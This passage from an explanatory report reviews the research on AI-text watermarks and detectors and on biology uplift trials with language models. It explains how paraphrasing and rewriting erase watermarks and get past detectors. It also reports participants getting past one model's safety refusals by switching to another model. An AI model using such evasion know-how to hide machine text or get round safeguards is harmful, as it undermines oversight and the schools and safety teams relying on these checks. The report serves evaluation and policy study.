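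Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, doubt that the assumptions hold in practice. In their tests on three text watermarks, long series of automatic changes removed the mark only 26% of the time. When human reviewers discarded the texts that had become worse, the success rate fell to about 10%. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with people, and its mistakes built up over many steps. Even after hundreds of changes, language models could always identify which of two original texts a result came from, so the process was far from the thorough mixing the proof requires.

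These results are evidence against one slow method of removal, but they are much weaker evidence that watermarks survive rewriting. A text can lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to the original, as a quarter of these texts did. Success rates also varied widely, and the most successful combination of method and watermark still worked 49% of the time after the human review. That review used ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination. A single paraphrase in Xue's tests did far more damage than the average here, probably partly because the texts were shorter.

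Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, built a watermark that provably survives cropping and a fixed rate of random substitutions and deletions. It uses ideas from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after damage. The model's random choices follow a code that looks random to anyone without the key, so the watermark doesn't noticeably change the output. A detector with the key can recognise the code even when parts are missing.

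Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, went further and allowed an adversary to choose the edits, including insertions. Their watermark survives as long as the edits stay below a fixed share of the text, which may be small but doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. The proof also needs a standard cryptographic assumption, a large vocabulary and a model whose word choices are hard to predict through much of the text. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains the last condition by noting that if all the unpredictability were in a few sentences, an editor could make every edit there.

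*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) removes the need for a large vocabulary by assuming an unproved conjecture. In its theorem, the share of edits that the watermark tolerates varies with roughly the seventh power of a number that reflects how freely the model can choose its words, so halving that number divides the tolerated share by about 128. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a watermark will survive ordinary redrafting.

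These proofs don't contradict Zhang's, because they limit the editor in different ways. Suppose a theorem guaranteed detection as long as an editor changed no more than 5% of the words. In a 1,000-word essay, the guarantee would cover up to 50 changed words. Zhang's attacker may replace all 1,000, provided that the essay remains as good. The watermarks that survive editing are weak ones in Zhang's terms, and Zhang's theorem applies only to strong ones.

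Golowich and Moitra accept this limit. They see robust watermarks as aimed at "honest" editors, who only want to improve the text, and "lazy" ones, such as a student who asks a model for an essay just before the deadline. Watermarks could still catch many such people, since detectors often identify over 90% of unedited watermarked texts of a few hundred words. A more determined person can run the text through a paraphraser or use a downloadable model that has no watermark.

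## Plagiarism checkers and AI-text detectors on edited writing

Schools that can't test an essay for a watermark have to rely on plagiarism checkers and AI-text detectors. Rewriting weakens both, though how much it weakens the detectors depends on who wrote the first draft. The best detectors of late 2026 are far more accurate than those of 2023.

### Matching sources and recognising a style

A plagiarism checker splits a document into short runs of words and searches for the same runs in a database of web pages, publications and earlier student work. A teacher can show the matching passages side by side, so the student can examine and dispute the evidence. But changing one word changes every run that contains it, so those runs no longer match and the overlap shrinks quickly as a person rewrites. Text from a language model may have no overlap even before anyone edits it, because the model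 normally composes new sentences.

AI-text detectors don't need a source text for comparison. Some use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Others, such as the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram, are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. A classifier can also learn vocabulary habits. According to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), "notably" appears 27 times as often in text that a model has edited as in human writing. A person who edits a machine's draft replaces some of these typical choices, and when a person and a model write an essay together, each one's sentences weaken the evidence from the other's. The detector produces only a score or a label, which a student can't check against anything.

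### Machine drafts that people edit

Early tests of detectors mostly ignored editing by people. Artemova, Lucas and colleagues point out in *Beemo* (2024) that RAID, a benchmark from the same year, has 6.2 million texts but none that a person edited after a machine wrote it. For their own benchmark, 25 experienced editors corrected facts, style and flow in 2,187 answers from ten open models, aiming to improve the text rather than to fool a detector. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each answer, but the editors changed about 70% on average.

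Binoculars, a detector that relies on how predictable a text is, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.84 on the unedited answers and 0.61 on the edited ones. Artemova and colleagues don't give detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, but if the scores for human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, these areas correspond to catching about 18% of machine texts before editing and 3% after, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detector that did best on unedited text fell less, from 0.88 to 0.78, which on the same assumption means catching about 25% of machine texts before editing and 11% after. When a language model did the editing, the area for Binoculars fell only to about 0.79. The test used only free detectors, which struggled even with unedited text, so the results are better evidence that human editing hurts detection than of how much it hurts today.

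*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that scores how much a model has edited a text, from 0 to 1. On the Beemo texts, human editing lowered the score in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. Several of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the Pangram detector, so this result comes from a detector maker. *MixDetect* (2026), which scores individual words, also reports lower scores when people edit machine text, but almost no change when they edit human text. An average drop in score doesn't show how many texts would avoid being flagged.

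Commercial detectors did much better on essays that people wrote together with a model. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues had 99 people write in an editor that logged whether each word came from the person or the model. They kept 362 texts, 95 of which people had written alone. On average, a text switched between human and machine wording 23 times. The researchers counted a text as AI-generated if the model had supplied at least half of it. Their published scores imply that Pangram caught about 97% of these texts and GPTZero about 90%.

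The test counted texts as human even if they were up to half machine-written. By that definition, the false positive rates were 15.5% for Pangram and 11.5% for GPTZero, which would be intolerable for wholly human essays. The scores imply that the human group had about 148 texts, of which about 53 contained some machine wording. Pangram flagged about 23 texts in the group, and all 23 could have been among those 53. The writers had no reason to disguise the model's share, so the test shows how detectors handle ordinary joint writing, not rewriting meant to evade them.

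A complete rewrite usually gets past a detector that judges wording. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Pangram 4.1 labelled the prose human in 96% of them, and Claude Fable 5.2, when simply asked for a judgement, did so in all of them. These labels are correct, because people did write the prose, but they don't help a school find out whether a student did their own thinking.

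The same researchers, one of whom works for Pangram Labs, also asked the models where the ideas came from. Fable 5.2 recognised machine ideas in 98% of these stories, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The percentages suggest that there were only about 50 stories. IdeaLens, a detector that judges an outline instead of the wording, detected 68% of them. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports a detection rate of 91.1%, with 0.6% false positives, on documents whose ideas and wording both came from a model.

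Detecting a model's ideas is probably easier in fiction than in schoolwork. A story can have almost any plot, so the plots a model tends to produce may be recognizable. An essay on the causes of the French Revolution will usually cover bread prices and the royal debt, whether the student got them from a model or from the textbook.

### Human drafts that a model edits

A student may also write an essay herself and ask a model to correct the English, which many schools allow. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five models polish 300 human texts to different degrees and ran 12 detectors on the 14,700 resulting versions. At the thresholds they chose, most of the detectors flagged between 1% and 8% of the original texts. When GPT-4o was told to make extremely minor changes, those detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the results. More polishing often made little difference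 to the rate. One detector flagged 48% of texts with minor changes and 52% of those with major ones, so its flags were almost no help in judging how much the model had done.

EditLens was trained on edited text in an attempt to detect it better. In its developers' tests, it classified texts as human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73% for an earlier version of Pangram.

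Later commercial versions still flag a lot of polished writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts and had Gemini 3 Flash either improve the prose or write a new abstract from the article. Neither commercial detector flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. For the same years, the results after the model's work were:

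| What the model did | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Improved the author's abstract | 64% | 38% |
| Wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |

The detectors clearly flag drafted text more than polished text, but the difference is too small to base a punishment on. The instructions also asked for more than grammar correction, so these rates probably overstate the risk for a student who only has her spelling fixed. A commercial rewriting tool got nearly all the machine text past both detectors, so honest users of a permitted tool could be more likely to be flagged than determined cheats.

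Some detectors offer a "mixed" label for such cases, but it is less reliable than the plain "AI" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both commercial detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT. The detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as well raised Pangram's false positive rate considerably, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted less confident verdicts.

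AI polishing can also make detectors less accurate on human-written Arabic. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o, used as the detector, correctly recognised 99.2% of human articles, but only 87% after Llama 3 had polished a quarter of each text.

### What a flag is worth

How much a school can trust a flag depends on both the detector and the share of students who cheat. Suppose 10,000 students each hand in an essay, and a model wrote 500 of them (5%). The lower false positive rate in the table and the 38% in the last row come from published tests, and the other rates are illustrative.

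| Case | Machine-written essays caught | Honest essays flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false positives | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 40% detection, 1% false positives | 200 | 95 | 68% |
| 40% detection, 0.02% false positives | 200 | 2 | 99% |
| As above, but a fifth of honest students have a model polish their essays, and the detector flags 38% of those | 200 | 724 | 22% |

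If students' editing lowers detection from 90% to 40%, the school misses 300 of the 500 machine-written essays instead of 50. Its accusations also become less reliable, because it catches fewer cheats but flags just as many honest students. With a false positive rate of 0.02%, nearly all the accusations are correct again, but the school still misses 300 of the essays. At that rate, permitted polishing does far more damage than ordinary false positives.

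False-positive rates as low as 0.02% are realistic for some kinds of text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Desai and colleagues found no false positives for Pangram and one for Gemini 4 Carbon among 9,687 English texts. They also found that both detectors caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones.

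Detectors may find student essays harder to classify. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) points out that the human texts in studies of editing are usually written freely, with no brief, compulsory sections or required length. School assignments often have all three, which could make honest essays more uniform and so more like a machine's. In Karr's sample of recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Some of the writers may have used a model, but the gap is a reason for schools to test a detector separately in each subject.

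The detection rate can also fall sharply when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts, and trained detectors with a false positive rate of 1%. A detector trained on a company's earlier models caught over 99% of the rewrites by its last model before one generation change, but only 3.8% of those by its first model after the change. Pangram also missed most of the newer model's rewrites.

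Retraining on the new model's text largely solved this, but covering all 23 versions introduced other errors. Running 23 separate detectors together wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged under 1% but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites. A school that buys a detector based on last year's test therefore has little idea how many essays the detector will miss this year.

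### Searching the provider's own records

A provider can store every answer its model writes and compare suspect text with that store instead of judging style. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. Their software scores how similar the text is to each stored answer and flags the text if the highest score passes a threshold. Rewriting changes the words but mostly keeps the meaning, so a rewritten answer can still match the stored original.

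"Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense" tested *retrieval*, which checks a text against a store of a model's past outputs. The stores held 15 million machine-written passages, and a paraphrasing model rewrote a sample of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, retrieval found 97% of the paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80% in one based on Wikipedia. In a separate test at the same false positive rate, paraphrasing cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, a detector based on style, from 70.3% to 4.6%. Keyword search worked better for retrieval than comparison by meaning, catching 95% of paraphrases in one test compared with 75%, probably because names and technical terms tend to survive paraphrasing.

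Larger stores make the search harder, because a human-written text is more likely to resemble something in them. Thousands of students ask about the French Revolution, so an essay written without help could easily resemble one of the answers. Detection in the Wikipedia collection fell from 90% to 80% as the store grew from one million passages to 15 million. Krishna and colleagues note that a popular service may answer millions of requests a day, so even their largest store might hold only a few days' output. The search also works poorly on short extracts, finding fewer than a quarter of 20-word paraphrases.

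Retrieval also creates a serious privacy risk. The provider has to keep everyone's answers, and anyone who can query the store can learn whether a particular text came from the model. An employer could paste in an anonymous complaint to find out whether its author had used the service. If the provider deletes its records after 30 days, the evidence may be gone before the end of term. Like a provider's monitoring records, the store covers only that provider's own models.

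*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that repeated automatic paraphrasing cut retrieval accuracy by 75%. It was unclear, however, whether the search had missed the same content in different words or the content itself had changed. If the meaning had changed enough, finding no match may have been correct.

### Whose text it is

If a student rewrites an AI-generated essay herself, it becomes her own work at some point, but researchers disagree about where that point is.

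A detector can try to identify the machine-written sentences in a text when each sentence has a single author. *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* (2024) attempted this with 1,445 essays that 63 people had written with a GPT-3 assistant. The best method reached an agreement score of 0.52 with the true labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because authorship often switched between person and model every few sentences. When a person or a model rewrites the other's paragraph, both contribute to every sentence, so a detector has no boundary between human and machine sentences to find.

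Using more categories than "human" and "AI" helps to describe edited texts, but it doesn't settle what a school should allow. *Unibuc* (2026) describes a competition that used six categories, including "machine-written, then human-edited" and "human-written, then machine-polished". Many of the datasets that Desai and colleagues used count prose as AI-written if a model edited it at all, even if it changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only above a certain amount of editing. Flagging a lightly corrected essay can therefore count as a correct detection under one standard and a false positive under another.

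Dycke and colleagues compared seven definitions of AI-generated text. One of them, much like a rule a school might set, permits sentences that a model produced when asked to polish the language and forbids other machine sentences. Under that definition, GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flagged 54% and 60% of the permitted sentences. This is to be expected, because a detector is given the sentence and not the request behind it. Better analysis of wording won't solve this, so a school needs to decide what help it allows and then look for evidence of that help.

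### What institutions do with the results

OpenAI withdrew its public detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate, but by 2026 some institutions trusted detectors enough to act on their results. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen one category of submissions that year and rejected 178 papers without review, 18.4% of the total. If Pangram's false positive rate on abstracts also holds for these papers, nearly all of the 178 probably contained some machine wording, but that is much weaker evidence that a machine produced the ideas.

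Individual accusations can still be wrong. In May 2026 critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The author was later cleared.

Karr and colleagues recommend treating a score as weak evidence and also considering drafts, revision histories, the student's declared AI use and the student's explanation of the work. Revision histories don't always reveal where text came from. Dycke's group logged every edit but still discarded 90 of their 452 texts, mainly because people had pasted in passages from elsewhere that might have come from another model. A log also can't show whether someone typed in an answer from a second screen.

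Supervised exams let a teacher watch students work, and oral exams let a teacher test what they understand, but none of these studies measured whether such exams catch more cheating or treat honest students more fairly. In the example with 40% detection and 1% false positives, talking to each of the 295 flagged students for ten minutes would take about 49 hours. These conversations might clear many of the 95 honest students who were flagged, but they would miss the 300 students whose machine-written essays the detector did not flag.

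## Trials of what novices achieve in biology with a language model

Most students can turn a model's partial draft into an essay, but far fewer people can grow cells or assemble DNA from written advice. In biology, the work left after the model answers may therefore protect more than the filter does. Trials with people can measure how hard that work is. Each participant has to get useful answers from the model, judge which are right, and carry them out. Someone who gets around a filter may still fail because they can't do the rest of the work.

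These trials also indicate the most a filter could achieve, because a filter can only remove the uplift that the unguarded model would have given. If people with an unguarded model do no better on a task than people with the internet, even a perfect filter would not reduce what people can achieve on that task.

Early trials found little uplift. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), biology experts and students made slightly more accurate plans with GPT-4, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. The study had 100 participants, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also describes an exercise by the research institute RAND, in which plans made with a language model were not significantly more viable than plans made without one. Both studies graded only written plans and used models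 that are now several generations old.

### Biology problems on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight benchmarks. Some participants could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The others had only the internet, without AI search summaries. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

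The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is actually an *odds ratio*, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, so their odds were 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or a success rate of about 18%, close to the paper's "over 17%". Accuracy with models was thus about three and a half times as high. From the same 5% baseline, the confidence interval corresponds to success rates of about 12% to 27%. This is substantial uplift, though novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

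Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models, so the comparison partly reflects the extra time the novices had.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a collection of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. These gaps look larger than they would for someone who had to choose a model in advance, because the best model was picked after the results were known. Even so, novices seem to have missed much of what the models could offer. About 83% described trying to verify a model's answer,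 and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score better.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. This is weak evidence that people with a model do better than the model alone, because the test used only 18 of the questions and a few participants found some of them online.

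Zhang and colleagues combined two experimental designs. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered all the written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions, which reduced the effect of differences in ability. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one coding task, with or without models.

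The alternating design gets a lot of data from few people, but the results for six of the eight benchmarks depend on how those ten people worked. Some participants in the study had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than a typical novice would. On the coding tasks, the researchers compared different people, and only about 15 attempted each task, so one very able programmer could noticeably change a group's average.

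In one long virology task, novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given both groups the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed much of the models' advantage because nobody had to search for it. If they are right, a filter that withholds only what a good paper contains won't do much to stop someone who already has the paper. But the evidence comes from one task, and its instructions accidentally left out a required part.

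### What people's notes show about safeguards

According to the paper's abstract, 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards. The study didn't ask them about this directly. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph or more in response to general questions about their experience, such as what had frustrated them. A language model then labelled these notes, and the figure is the share of participants whose notes never received the label for difficulty with safeguards.

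The 89.6% would include people who met several refusals but didn't think them worth mentioning, and people whose questions never triggered a safeguard, since many of the benchmark questions concern ordinary laboratory technique. The labelling was also unreliable, because a separate label for refusals by a model was applied to 24.7% of the people using models and to 22.1% of the people who had no model.

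It is also unclear how many people the percentage is based on. Every percentage published for the model group corresponds to a whole number of people out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants. The researchers probably counted some people more than once, perhaps because those people took part in several benchmarks.

When the researchers gave the long virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts, which is better evidence that the safeguards sometimes worked. Participants had access to many models, so a refusal by one needn't have stopped them. Their notes may therefore reflect the least restrictive model available more than the safeguards on any particular one.

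Zhang and colleagues found that substantial uplift remained with safeguards in place. They also conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations, but their experiment can't show this because no group used the same models without safeguards. Such a group might have scored no higher or twice as high.

The paper also suggests that plausible but wrong answers may deter people better than refusals, since a determined user who is refused knows to try elsewhere. But anyone sending a matched benign request would get the same wrong answer, and an honest researcher could lose weeks to it or make an unsafe mistake. The researchers didn't compare the two responses experimentally.

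### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had participants do laboratory work by hand. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 to a group with models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

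Participants worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

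The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The *risk ratio* is the first rate divided by the second:

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

People with models therefore succeeded about a fifth less often, but there were only nine successes across both groups. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. With two more successes in the model group, the ratio would have been 1.18. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

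Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore good evidence against the very large effects some people feared, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

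Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that novices with language models would succeed 1.42 times as often as those without on a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of falling in that range if the model is right. Under this model, the probability that language models helped at all is 85.5%.

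This estimate is *post hoc*, meaning that the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, in response to the low completion rates. Choosing an analysis that late makes it easier to settle on one that happens to find an effect, although Hong and colleagues got similar pooled estimates from several versions. The interval still includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and a doubling. Neither calculation establishes or rules out a real benefit from the models.

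The detailed results suggest a modest benefit. The model group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. The steps aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

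### How much a filter could have prevented

The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, so the trial can't show how well output classifiers work, but it can show roughly how much uplift they could have prevented. On the main measure, the observed uplift was slightly negative, so a filter would have had none to remove. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the success rate with models would be 2.62 × 6.6% = 17%, taking the internet group's rate as exact. Even a perfect filter would then have stopped at most about 11 people in every 100 from finishing.

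That limit applies only to similar people, tasks and models. The trial made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the equipment and materials, simplifying some tasks and not requiring participants to join them into one project. But participants couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could enable.

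The limit also may not hold for people with more skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself are more likely to work faster and get help with troubleshooting. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of information could benefit far more from one good answer than a novice who can't act on it.

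### Why the two trials came out so differently

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Questions and coding on a computer | Laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Safeguards | In place | Output classifiers off |
| Measure of success | Correct answers | Completing three core tasks |
| Internet alone | About 5% | 6.6% |
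| With models | Over 17% | 5.2% |

The two trials used similar models from 2025, so model differences probably explain little of the gap. Safeguards can't explain it either, because uplift was larger in the trial where they were left on.

The most obvious explanation is that a model can supply knowledge but not practice. Someone learning to handle cells has to learn to tell by eye whether the cells look healthy, and to work without contaminating them. Participants in both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because video shows movements that are hard to describe in words.

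However, manual skill was less of an obstacle than this suggests. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that relying on lab inexperience is a weak security strategy, since the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. The cell culture result fits their argument, but the low completion rate for the core tasks counts against it, at least for people with eight weeks and no teacher.

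Wrong advice also held people back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for molecular cloning, the task in which participants assembled DNA. The task starts with a planning step that needs only a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as requesting the right materials. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so poor laboratory technique looked like the main reason for failure.

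According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people combined suitable materials with a suitable method. With those 29 as the denominator, the success rate in the hands-on part was 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. The people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone else up to 41%. But many participants had already failed at planning, the kind of work where a language model should be most useful.

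Novices often can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. In the computer-based trial, participants who used models and said they were 100% confident in an answer were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a novice who is confident in a wrong answer can lose days of work before seeing the mistake in the results.

Participants may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Participants who uploaded more images, or used the models more overall, did no better at cell culture. Better habits might still have helped, because people may use a model more when they are struggling, which could hide a benefit.

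Finally, the two trials measured success differently. Suppose a project needs three correct decisions and a model raises the chance of getting each one right from 5% to 17%. If the decisions are independent and nobody gets a second try, the chance of getting all three right rises almost fortyfold, from about 0.01% to 0.5%. But in a group of 77 people, probably nobody would finish the project with or without a model. Real participants can notice failures and try again, which raises both figures. Even so, a small trial of a long project can easily fail to show a large gain on single questions.

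### What has changed with stronger models

Four new leading models appeared while the laboratory trial was running, so it was partly out of date before it ended. The count comes from an article by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The models of late 2026 are much stronger still.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The newer models also handle poorly written questions better, which matters for novices because they may not know what details to include. Both changes suggest that novices would get more uplift if the trial were repeated.

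Complete plans are still difficult for models, though. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design whole molecular cloning experiments. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, scored 30.6% overall and produced an acceptable protocol in 27% of attempts. Given ten attempts at each of 50 protocol tasks, it solved 36 at least once.

Most of the failures were near misses. The models rarely lacked basic knowledge, and they made errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely check for. Such a biologist might repair a flawed plan or pick out the good one among ten, but a novice with the same ten plans may not know which to trust. Completing a model's output in this way takes expertise, so for now trained people probably benefit much more from these models than beginners do. That advantage will shrink if models learn to check their own plans.

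AI companies have run newer trials with people, but their results are hard to compare with those of the laboratory trial. The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 lists two, one on writing virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's evaluations, gives the average number of critical failures in the protocols:

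| Model that participants used | Critical failures per protocol |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

Nobody produced a complete protocol with any of the models, and in the scenario trial the graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Mythos Preview seems to have helped more than the earlier models. But participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, so differences between the groups of people may account for some of the improvement. These trials ended with a written document, and the laboratory trial shows that much can still go wrong after that.

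Anthropic's later bacteriophage exercise with Mythos 5.2 points to considerable uplift on written work, but it had no comparison group. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High capability for biological and chemical risk, and describes added safeguards. OpenAI chose that classification as a precaution, without waiting for laboratory results, and it doesn't measure how many novices would succeed.

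No research group appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with the models of 2026, though Active Site has said that it intends to repeat its own. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift. So they don't expect risk to rise in proportion to novices' success in a laboratory, presumably because an outbreak also depends on motive, materials and many further steps.

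Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, with faster benchmarks in between. The first cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Much of that was the fixed cost of designing the tasks and recruiting participants, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop. Building them early seems sensible when a trial can take longer than the gap between model generations. However, it means harmless users may face restrictions because of a danger nobody has yet demonstrated.

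### The same model with safeguards on and off

Neither of the two main trials measured how much protection a safeguard provides. One left the safeguards on and the other turned the output classifiers off, but the people, tasks and measures of success all differed too. A direct test would randomly assign similar people to three groups, with the same harmless tasks and the same amount of time:

- the internet alone
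- the internet and a model with its safeguards on
- the internet and the same model with its safeguards off

Comparing the three success rates would show how much uplift the safeguard removes once people have rewritten, combined or completed the answers. No such trial appears to have been published.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos already provide the necessary pairs of models. They differ only in their safeguards in version 5.2 and, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), in version 5.1 too. Researchers approved to use Mythos could give Fable to one group and Mythos to another, though any safeguards that remain on Mythos would make it an imperfect control.

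Choosing the tasks would be harder. Participants should work on something harmless, but a good safeguard lets harmless requests through, so the two model groups might receive identical help. Researchers could instead train a classifier to block a harmless subject, such as baking bread, and then ask participants to bake a loaf. Anthropic's first biology classifier for Fable 5 came close to this, because it sent almost all biology questions to the weaker Opus 5. A trial of ordinary laboratory tasks at that time could have compared people with and without the classifier.

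The researchers would also have to decide whether participants may use other companies' models. Forbidding this would measure the safeguard in isolation and probably make it look stronger than it is in practice. If participants may use other models, as those in the computer-based trial could, the trial measures how much protection one company's safeguard adds when alternatives are available. A company needs that figure to decide whether to keep a costly filter. A government considering a rule for every company needs to know what would happen if all available models had similar safeguards.

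A full laboratory version would have to be very large. If 6% of novices finished with the internet alone and 12% with an unguarded model, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the safeguard halved the gain, so that 9% finished with the guarded model, detecting the difference between the two model groups would take about 1,600 people in each. Even at a tenth of the first trial's cost per person, three groups of that size would cost about $6 million.

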